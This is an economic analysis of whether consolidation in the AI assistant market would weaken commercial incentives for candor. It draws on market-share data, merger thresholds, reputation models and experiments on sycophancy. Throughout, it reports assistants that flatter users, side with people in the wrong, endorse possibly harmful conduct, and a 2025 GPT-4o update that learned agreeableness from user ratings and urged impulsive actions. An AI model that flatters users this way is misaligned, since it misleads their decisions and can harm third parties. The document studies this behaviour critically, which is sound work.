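# Would market consolidation weaken commercial pressure for honest AI assistants?

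## The question, its terms and the market for AI assistants

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users, ahead of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask assistants about their homework, computer code, symptoms and quarrels, and the accurate answer is often one they would prefer not to hear. Developers earn money from subscriptions, advertising and fees from other businesses, so they have a commercial interest in how users react to unwelcome answers. Economists have long studied how the number of competing firms affects the quality of what they sell. For assistants, the question is whether a developer would gain more or less from honesty in a market with fewer developers and with users who find it harder to leave.

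### Candor, flattery and market power

Candor means telling users what the model's evidence supports, including unwelcome facts, doubts and the model's own errors. Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Sometimes only the tone shifts, as when an assistant praises a weak essay before correcting it. The substance can also shift, even when every sentence is true. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants said which way they leaned on a decision before discussing it with an assistant. The assistant gave 63% more arguments for the participant's side than against it.

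An assistant can learn to agree with users without anyone programming it to. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. Suppose that people who see two equally accurate answers pick the one that agrees with them 55 times in 100. The reward model learns this slight preference and gives answers that agree with the user a slightly higher score. An assistant trained hard on that score can end up agreeing nearly always. The same procedure would teach an assistant to be candid if people slightly preferred candid answers.

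Commercial pressure is how much a developer's profit changes when its assistant becomes slightly more candid. The pressure favors candor if profit rises and flattery if it falls. Concentration is the share of a market that its few largest firms hold, and consolidation is a rise in that share, whether through mergers, exits or one firm's growth.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Concentration can suggest market power but does not prove it, since a firm with 60% of users has little market power if they can all easily leave at any time. In merger guidelines that they replaced in 2023, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (2010) wrote that a merger enhances market power if weaker competition is likely to lead firms to raise prices, reduce output, innovate less "or otherwise harm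 customers". An assistant that became less candid after a merger would fall under that last phrase.

### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

The argument that consolidation threatens honesty has four premises:

1. Enough users value candor to act on it, by choosing a candid assistant or dropping a flattering one.
2. Rivalry turns those choices into revenue, because a user who leaves one developer can take the subscription to another.
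3. Consolidation makes leaving harder. Fewer alternatives remain, and those that remain may not be worth the switching cost, meaning what a user loses in money, time, data or comfort by moving.
4. A developer freed from rivals will let candor slip.

The first premise contains two claims, that users want candor and that they can recognize it. A user who can't recognize candor can't act on a preference for it. The fourth premise needs separate support, because a developer without rivals could simply leave an honest assistant unchanged. One reason to expect a change is that candor costs money. Staff have to test for flattery, collect training data that reward unwelcome truths, and sometimes hold back a release, and a firm under no threat may decide to save that money. Another reason is that flattery might raise revenue even when no users are leaving, if contented users talk longer or buy more.

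Now suppose that users reward flattery. A developer whose assistant tells an aspiring novelist that the manuscript is not ready loses that user to a competitor whose assistant praises it. Each developer lets its assistant flatter users because its competitors do, and having more competitors makes it riskier to stop. On this view, competition pushes developers toward flattery, and consolidation reduces that pressure.

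The second argument gives a weaker result than the first. When a developer loses its commercial reason to be candid, the cost of providing candor still pushes quality down. Losing the commercial reason to flatter lets a monopolist be candid without losing business, but it may use that freedom for something else. Candor would still depend on another influence, such as the convictions of the people in charge, a regulator or the fear of lawsuits.

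The evidence on which first premise is true is mixed. One study, by Conlon and Schwardmann, found that people were slightly less willing to reuse an assistant that had been made more flattering. Both premises could also be true, because a programmer who needs working code and a lonely person who wants company may reward different behavior from the same product.

### Pressure as a product of two numbers

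A simple formula shows where the two arguments meet:

*commercial pressure = profit per user × users gained or lost through a small rise in candor*

If *m* is the profit per user and *N* is the number of users, which depends on the level of candor *c*, the pressure is *m* × d*N*/d*c*. The formula excludes the cost of producing candor. A developer that has already found its most profitable level of candor will have balanced the pressure against that cost, so a fair comparison between two markets holds candor fixed and changes only the market.

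Consolidation tends to raise the profit per user but lower the number of users who switch when candor changes. A firm with market power can charge more or show more advertisements, and its users have fewer alternatives. The figures below are invented.

| | Profit per user per year | Users gained by slightly more candor | Pressure toward candor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consolidation | $20 | 100,000 | $2.0 million |
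| After, if users hardly move | $50 | 30,000 | $1.5 million |
| After, if users still move fairly often | $50 | 60,000 | $3.0 million |

Users are less likely to switch in both of the later cases. In the last one, the pressure toward candor still grows by half because each user who switches is worth two and a half times as much. The break-even point is 40,000 users switching. Users' tastes determine the direction of the pressure, while consolidation changes its size. If users punish candor, every figure in the last two columns becomes negative, and the same consolidation reduces the pressure toward flattery to $1.5 million or raises it to $3.0 million.

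The two factors also have a common cause. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit can afford a high margin only because few customers leave when the price goes up. At that price the margin *m* equals *N* divided by the number of users whom a one-dollar increase would drive away. Substituting this into the formula gives

*pressure = N × (users gained per unit of candor ÷ users lost per dollar of price)*

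The fraction in brackets is the price rise that would just cancel the gain in users from a little more candor. If consolidation makes users 60% less responsive to both price and candor, the fraction stays the same, and so does the pressure on a firm of the same size. This is the break-even case of 40,000 users. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if users' responsiveness to candor falls by a larger percentage than their responsiveness to price. Showing that users become harder to lose is not enough. The larger fall could easily happen, since anyone can read a price and few can measure candor, but it needs its own evidence.

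The formula makes two simplifications that matter for assistants. Most users pay nothing, so they have no price to respond to, and the cancellation may fail for them. The formula also counts only users who join or leave. If switching costs kept every user with a provider they would otherwise leave, the formula would put the pressure at zero, yet a developer could still profit from flattery that lengthened conversations with advertisements beside them. OpenAI already has an advertising business, which a company spokesman described as "scaling rapidly", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

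### How concentrated the market is

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has the most detailed public data on the US consumer market. Zou works for Profound, which sells tools that brands use to track how AI assistants mention them, so the employer has a stake in the subject but no obvious stake in which assistant leads. In June 2026 Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults from the online panel Prolific who had used an assistant in the past month, and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. ChatGPT was the main assistant, meaning the one that handles most of a person's tasks, for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

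Overall use is spread more evenly than main use. In the month before the survey, 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, a gap of about 8 points, compared with 33 points for main users. Many people therefore have a second assistant available, though only about 43% use different assistants for different kinds of task.

Newer figures measure web visits instead. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), compiled by the marketing firm Momentic, gives each assistant's share of visits in October, as estimated by the analytics company Similarweb. These figures exclude use through phone apps and inside other software, which understates use of Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in particular. They also leave out Meta AI.

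| Assistant | Main assistant, US, June 2026, % (Zou) | Web visits, US, October 2026, % (Momentic) | Web visits, world, October 2026, % (Momentic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.2 | 62.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 16.5 | 24.7 |
| Claude | 7.0 | 14.8 | 11.7 |
| Copilot | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Grok | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Meta AI | 0.6 | not counted | not counted |
| Perplexity | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
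| Concentration index | about 4,100 | about 4,460 | about 3,970 |
| Rise if Gemini and Claude merged | 356 | 488 | 578 |

The index in the table is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the usual measure of market concentration among competition authorities. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Zou's shares give 58.2² + 25.4² + 7.0² and so on, or about 4,100, of which ChatGPT contributes 3,387. The exact survey weights make little difference. When Zou weights the sample to all US adults, ChatGPT falls to 52% and Gemini rises to about 31%, but the three leaders' shares still give an index near 3,700.

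Under *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The firms can try to rebut the presumption. These guidelines still shape merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

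A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. If Gemini and Claude came under one owner, the index would rise by 2 × 25.4 × 7.0, or about 356 points, on Zou's figures, and their combined share would be 32.4%. This hypothetical merger would meet both tests. A merger of Claude and Copilot would add only 57 points and meet neither. OpenAI would raise the index by more than 100 points if it bought any assistant with more than 0.9% of main users.

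These calculations assume a single market for assistants, and an authority might well define narrower ones. For coding tasks, Zou found shares of 39% for ChatGPT, 33% for Claude and 15% for Gemini. If coding were a separate market, a merger of Gemini and Claude would add 990 points there, nearly three times as much as in the market as a whole.

The merger would also directly affect the second factor of the pressure formula. If users who leave Claude spread over the other assistants in proportion to those assistants' shares, about 27% of them go to Gemini. A company that owned both would keep those users, so it would lose fewer users if Claude's quality fell. The thresholds apply only to mergers, however. If a developer reached an 80% share because its competitors gave up, the market would be just as consolidated, but the authorities would have no merger to review.

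### Users, revenue and entry

Shares of main users are a poor guide to shares of revenue. In August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion and Anthropic's was a reported $65 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic therefore earned more than OpenAI, although Claude had about an eighth as many main users as ChatGPT in Zou's survey. Later figures also put Anthropic ahead. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), while Landymore put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November.

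Much of the difference comes from customers whom a consumer survey does not reach. About 45% of Anthropic's revenue comes from its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software, paying by the amount of text it processes (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Some consumers also bring in far more revenue than others. Zou found that 34% of Claude's users were on a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Gemini's. Users do not always pay for their own plans, and an employer or school provides 72% of paid Copilot plans. If the employer chooses the assistant, a worker who dislikes its flattery or its candor has to persuade the employer to switch before the provider loses any revenue.

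The leaders of a concentrated market have less market power if newcomers can enter it. Newcomers can enter the market for assistants mainly because of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. A company that wants to sell a more candid assistant can start from one of these models and avoid most of the cost of building its own.

A new competitor could start from open-weight models that are only months behind the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a common index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's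 Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Price is no obstacle either, since Moonshot sells access to Kimi at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

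Finding users is the harder part. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model in early 2025 that Raschka places 130 days behind the closed models of the time. By June 2026, 45% of the people in Zou's survey had heard of DeepSeek, and 0.6% used it as their main assistant. The same share mainly used Meta AI, although 77% had heard of it and Meta can show it to everyone who uses its social networks. A good, cheap model is evidently not enough to become many people's main assistant, and an entrant that competed on candor would also find it hard to show candor in an advertisement.

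Even so, positions in this market have shifted quickly. According to Momentic's worldwide figures, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 73.1% in October 2025 to 56.6% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.0% to 24.7% and Claude's from 2.3% to 11.7%. The market became less concentrated over that year, with the concentration index dropping from about 5,580 to about 3,970, though that is still more than twice the American threshold. Nearly all the gains went to two developers with their own frontier models rather than to smaller assistants.

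## Whether users reward candor or flattery

Commercial pressure favors candor only if users respond well to an assistant that tells them unwelcome things. In one large experiment, participants preferred an assistant that took their side in a quarrel. In another, participants slightly preferred an ordinary assistant to a more flattering one. The results may be compatible, even though they seem opposed, because the two research teams made different comparisons.

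### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants approve of what users do. They tested 11 models: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models. One set of questions contained 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered, mostly on Reddit. The models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans" according to the abstract, though the body of the paper gives 48%.

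Both figures are percentage points. The numbers behind them are in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. Among replies that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's action 39.1% of the time. The models averaged 87.4%, with rates from 77.2% to 94.3%. The gap is about 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase would have put the models at 58%, well below the lowest model's rate.

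Most replies took no clear position, and these rates exclude them. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people, and explicitly disapproved 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. The difference comes more from the models disapproving less often than from their endorsing more often.

The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human rate for these posts is zero only because the researchers selected them on that basis. A third set described possibly harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models sided with the writer in 47% of these cases on average. In the preprint, the rate for this set was 25% for the Gemini model, 29% for Claude, 57% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the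 spread suggests that a developer has some freedom in how approving its assistant is.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had sided against the person who posted about it. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, which was closer to real use, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

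Participants in the live chats rated the flattering assistant's answers 9% higher in quality than the critical assistant's. They also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Yet the flattery left these same participants 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. The vignette experiments gave similar results, with quality ratings up to 15% higher for the flattering answers.

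The live chats are a flawed test of whether users reward candor, because the critical assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. The researchers had sought out ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a good case, so a candid assistant would have sided with some users. Participants who disliked the critical assistant may have disliked its unfairness. The vignette experiments partly address this problem, although their participants had no quarrel of their own at stake. The critical reply there matched the verdict of human readers, and in the first experiment the flattering reply still raised willingness to return by 13%.

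Cheng and colleagues did not compare either assistant with a neutral version. They report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which would make neutrality hard to test.

The first vignette experiment also varied the tone of the replies. When the tone was plain, the flattering reply raised willingness to return by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. When both replies were warm and informal, its advantage shrank to 0.26 points, according to estimates in the preprint. In the published paper, this difference is not reliable after correction for the number of outcomes tested. If the difference is real, a developer could keep most of its users' goodwill by delivering criticism kindly, and candor would reduce willingness to return by less than the main result implies.

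### Decisions with money at stake

In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, each participant did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, choosing an investment and estimating a tax bill. Many of the tasks paid a bonus for a good answer. Participants did some tasks alone, some with an ordinary assistant and some with one instructed to help them feel confident in the option they already favored. The ordinary assistant took the participant's side in 62% of its arguments, and the more flattering one did so in 77%.

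Participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers carried out one of these choices for one participant in 100. About 65% wanted the same chatbot, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering version. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from no drop to a drop of three points. This is decent evidence that people doing such tasks don't want more flattery than they already get, but weak evidence that extra flattery puts them off.

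Participants rated the more flattering assistant only about 2% less useful, which looks especially small next to how much the extra flattery weakened the advice. Talking with the ordinary assistant brought people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. (Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the assistant to push people further apart.) The more flattering version narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, stated fewer facts, and gave the right answer less often. Participants may have lowered their ratings so little because they had no easy way to notice what was missing.

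Participants reacted more strongly to the quality of the underlying model than to reduced flattery. The researchers randomly switched between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and the newer GPT-5.2, without telling participants which one they had. GPT-5.2 raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 5.6 percentage points, nearly four times the effect of reducing flattery. Based on these results, a developer with a limited budget would attract more users by improving the model's general ability than by making it more candid.

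### A preferred middle level

The two sets of results are consistent if users like some flattery but not too much. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering assistant endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in the same conversations. Their experiment therefore compared a critical assistant with a more or less ordinary one, and users preferred the ordinary one. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with a more flattering one, users again preferred the ordinary one, but by a narrow margin. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation users like best.

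A simple curve shows what this would mean for commercial pressure. Let *f* be the assistant's level of flattery and *f\** the level users like best, and suppose that the number of users falls with the square of the distance between them:

*users = U − k(f − f\*)²*

Here *U* is the largest number of users the assistant could have, and *k* measures how much users care. An assistant 0.1 away from the preferred level loses 0.01*k* users, while one 0.5 away loses 0.25*k*, 25 times as many. A big step from a critical assistant to an ordinary one would therefore have a clear effect, and a modest step past the preferred level would have a faint one. The two teams observed roughly this pattern.

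If *m* is again the profit per user, the pressure toward candor is 2*mk*(*f* − *f\**). It is positive when the assistant flatters users more than they like, negative when it flatters them less, and zero at the level they prefer. A developer at that level could make its assistant slightly more candid and lose almost no users, though a large move to full candor could still drive away many. At least for small changes, then, there would be little pressure for consolidation to strengthen or weaken.

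Developers seem to have settled at a similar level of support for the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 further models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading assistants in September 2026. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, though the test could miss a drift of one or two points a year in either direction. The level could be stable because developers have found what users want, or because they all trained their models in similar ways on similar ratings, so stability alone can't show that users chose it.

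The other difficulty is that the two teams studied different topics. People may want support when they describe a quarrel and information when they choose an investment, so there may be no single level of flattery they prefer. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence for this. Before each decision, participants could ask for the assistant's help with that task instead of a later one. They did so more often when the task had a correct answer or was complex, and less often when it was a moral one. Neither team tried more than two levels of flattery in the same kind of conversation. A better test would give people with similar quarrels a critical, candid, ordinary or effusive assistant and record which ones they went back to.

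### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally ran a test of this kind on its users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the change to training, where it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this signal, which can favor agreeable answers, combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

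Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use with those of other users. These users seemed to like it. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a New York Times report in which four employees said that users preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Although some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, OpenAI released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

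OpenAI reversed the decision within days. By Sunday, April 27, staff monitoring usage and feedback had concluded that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

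The episode is some evidence that users reward flattery, since the more flattering model scored better on the company's measurements and the company acted on them. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and users may have liked those changes in spite of the flattery.

The withdrawal is harder to explain as a response to lost business. Four days is too short for many subscribers to cancel, and OpenAI does not mention any who did. OpenAI cites user feedback and its own published standard for model behavior, which discourages sycophancy. Managers may have feared that the complaints would drive users away later, or they may simply have thought the behavior was wrong. Either way, the company overruled a measured user preference while it had strong competitors, so competition did not force it to keep flattering people.

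### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

OpenAI had the opposite problem in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company used this feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

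The 0.1% figure understates the attachment. Fortune (2026) converted it to about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Conlon and Schwardmann cite 1 billion weekly users by 2026, which would make the number several times larger. The percentage also covers all users, although only paying subscribers had the option. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, who provide much more revenue per person than free users.

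The protesters had mixed reasons, and a demand for flattery doesn't explain all of them. Some were clearly attached to a model that had comforted them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o and found signs of companionship or a similar attachment in 27% of them. Other users, who had learned the model's quirks and built routines around its answers, described disrupted work. One called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

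*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set, more than 57,000 posts. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust it. Many protesters, then, were angry about losing a familiar product without notice, and would have been even if the product had been blunt.

Warmth doesn't require agreement, since a warm assistant can still tell a user that a plan will fail. OpenAI responded to the protests mostly by changing tone. It let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant sounded. OpenAI's notes on a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, also mention tone changes in response to user feedback. According to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by The New York Times, OpenAI had a commercial motive as well. In October 2025, the head of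 ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure because GPT-5 was not connecting well enough with users emotionally, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

So a fairly small group of users got GPT-4o restored and influenced the design of its successors. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who had no attachment to GPT-4o and did not know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to it. Both results can affect a developer's profits, since most users have no strong feelings about a particular model but a few will campaign to keep one.

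### Consumers and businesses

Different buyers have different reasons to want candor. For a given buyer, flattery is worth having if the pleasure it gives exceeds the expected cost of the mistakes it causes:

*value of flattery > extra chance of an uncorrected mistake × cost of the mistake*

Suppose flattery raises the chance of an uncorrected mistake by two percentage points. For someone planning a dinner that would cost $5 to replace, the expected loss is 10 cents, and a little praise may well be worth that. For a company checking a contract on which it could lose $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000.

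A third kind of user mainly wants comfort. This user values the conversation itself, and bad advice may do harm later or to somebody else. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, part of the harm fell on the other person in the quarrel, who did not get an apology.

Employees may, as users, enjoy an assistant's flattery, but their employer bears the losses from its mistakes, so an employer that compares assistants by testing them on its own work has good reason to ignore how pleasant they are. The closest experimental parallel is Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, where many participants earned a bonus for accuracy and were keener to have the assistant's help. But those participants were not paying for the assistant and risked only a small bonus.

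OpenAI's treatment of its business customers suggests that they also want models that don't change without warning. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organizations whose work relied on an older model could keep using some older models for a limited time. GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's API after it had disappeared from ChatGPT. A company that has built its procedures around a flattering model may therefore want that model to stay unchanged.

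Some businesses may even want flattery. A clothing shop might sell more if its website's chatbot praises whatever the customer picks out, and the customer bears the cost of a bad choice. Businesses that buy AI models therefore don't always reward candor, but they do when they rely on the answers themselves, as a bank does when it uses a model to check its own accounts.

The mix of buyers matters because consolidation may affect them differently. In the invented example below, a developer sells the same assistant to every type of buyer. The last column shows what happens if consolidation makes businesses half as likely to switch assistants over candor and nothing else changes.

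| Buyers | Profit per user per year | Users gained by slightly more candor | Pressure toward candor | Pressure if businesses respond half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | $5 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| People seeking comfort | $100 | −20,000 | −$2.0 million | −$2.0 million |
| Businesses that rely on the answers | $300 | 10,000 | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| All buyers | | | $1.0 million | −$0.5 million |

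If the users who want candor become the ones who rarely switch assistants, commercial pressure can shift toward flattery even though nobody's taste has changed. This couldn't happen if all users were alike, because weaker responses to candor could then reduce the pressure for it but not reverse it. When users differ, the direction of the pressure depends on which of them can still leave easily. If comfort seekers were the ones who rarely switched, the pressure toward candor would grow.

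A developer can avoid part of this conflict by selling different versions, or by letting users set the tone themselves, as OpenAI does. Each group then gets something closer to what it wants. This protects candor for businesses, but their demand for it no longer limits flattery of people seeking comfort.

### Immediate ratings and retention over months

A subscription earns money for as long as the user keeps it, so candor matters to a developer mainly for its effect on whether users are still paying months later. Nearly all the evidence covers a much shorter period.

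| Evidence | What it measures | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Stated likelihood of using the assistant again | Right after one conversation | Flattering preferred to critical |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choice of chatbot for a later task | Within a session of about an hour | Ordinary preferred to more flattering, slightly |
| OpenAI, tests before the April 2025 update | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | During a trial before release | Users liked the more flattering version |
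| OpenAI, use of GPT-4o | Share of all users who chose it on a given day | About five months after its return | 0.1%, with newer models as the default |

The third row includes the closest thing to a measure of retention, the daily return visits that employees described to The New York Times. These visits are better evidence than stated intentions because users actually chose to return, but they are a poor predictor of whether someone will renew a subscription in six months. The fourth row covers a longer period but compares models that differed in many ways besides flattery.

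OpenAI must know much more than this. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. The Decoder, again citing The New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates became ChatGPT's main measures of success. OpenAI does not say in its posts about GPT-4o how the flattering update affected these rates.

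Outside researchers would find the same information hard to collect. The New York Times describes a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the researchers had recruited them to use ChatGPT daily, so the study could not show who would otherwise have stopped. Small samples are another obstacle. If an assistant kept 90% of its subscribers each month and a change in flattery raised this to 91%, the developer would have 32% of its original subscribers after a year instead of 28%, and about 14% more revenue from that group in the final month. An experiment that followed two groups of 400 people for a month would have a standard error of about two percentage points and would probably miss the difference. A company that compared two groups of 100,000 users would detect it easily.

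The long-run effect may differ from the immediate one, in either direction. Users may learn to discount praise that they get every time. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after talking to the ordinary assistant than less frequent users did, which is consistent with experienced users allowing for its bias. Users may also eventually connect the consequences of bad advice with the assistant. On the other hand, some GPT-4o users became more attached to it over time, and a few described losing it as losing a trusted colleague.

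## Reputation when users cannot check the answers

An assistant that gives bad advice loses users only if they find out that the advice was bad, and for many questions they never do. A developer that values its reputation may be honest anyway. Economists have worked out the conditions under which this happens for other products, and consolidation changes several of them.

### What users can and cannot judge

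Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a chair, before they pay for it, and an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, once they use it. With a credence good, they often cannot judge the quality even after using it. One purchase can mix these types. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, counts a mechanic's work as an experience good, since the driver soon learns whether the car runs. But few drivers could tell whether the part the mechanic replaced was worn out.

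Assistants' answers are just as mixed. Users can judge an assistant's speed and tone in a free trial. Code is mostly an experience good because it runs or fails within minutes, although a security flaw may stay hidden for years. A medical answer is closer to a credence good. Most minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so a user who recovers can't tell whether the assistant was right to call the symptoms harmless.

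Praise for a business plan is harder still to judge. If the business fails two years later, the founder can blame the economy, a partner or bad luck. A founder who heard criticism and gave up never learns whether the business would have succeeded. Flattery pleases people immediately, but its harm tends to come from the parts of an answer that they judge late or never.

### When reputation keeps a firm honest

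Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. They assumed that managers care only about wealth and that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer can never again sell anything at the high-quality price. But the firm still has no reason to keep its promise if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. Future sales then bring no profit, so the firm loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers would expect it to cheat and pay only for the lowest quality.

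A price above cost keeps a firm honest when the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than the one-time gain. High profits would normally attract new firms until the profits disappeared. Klein and Leffler answer that firms spend the extra profit on things they cannot resell, such as advertising for a brand name. Such a firm may be no richer overall, but it would still lose future income if it cheated.

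For assistants, the condition needs two more factors, because users may not notice that an assistant has misled them and may not leave if they do:

*d × q × m / r ≥ G*

Here *d* is the chance that a user detects the dishonesty, *q* is the chance that a user who detects it leaves, *m* is the monthly profit margin on that user, *r* is the monthly discount rate and *G* is the developer's gain from dishonesty. Dividing *m* by *r* gives the present value of a margin that continues indefinitely. At a discount rate of 1% a month, $4 a month is worth $400 today. The table uses that rate and a *G* of $30 per user.

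| Chance of detection | Chance of leaving | Monthly margin | Expected loss from dishonesty | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $4.00 | $400 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | $0.20 | $20 | No |
| 5% | 100% | $4.00 | $20 | No |
| 5% | 100% | $10.00 | $50 | Yes |
| 5% | 40% | $10.00 | $20 | No |

If users always detect dishonesty, a $4 margin is enough to keep the developer honest, but a $0.20 margin, which might be all that a light user of a free service brings in, is not. If users detect dishonesty only 5% of the time, $4 is no longer enough, and the developer would need at least $6 a month from each user.

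Consolidation raises a developer's margin and makes users less likely to leave. If a developer with fewer rivals can earn $10 a month instead of $4, honesty is profitable again as long as everyone who notices dishonesty still leaves. But if only 40% leave, because few good alternatives remain or because they would lose their saved history, the expected loss is back at $20. The developer stays honest only if at least 60% of those who notice would leave.

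Consolidation may also change the chance of detection. People who use several assistants can notice a mistake by comparing answers, and consolidation leaves them fewer to compare. Klein and Leffler, however, argue that when customers share information only with family and friends, a larger firm gains less from cheating, because those people are more likely to be its customers too. A complaint about ChatGPT, for example, reaches many other people who use it.

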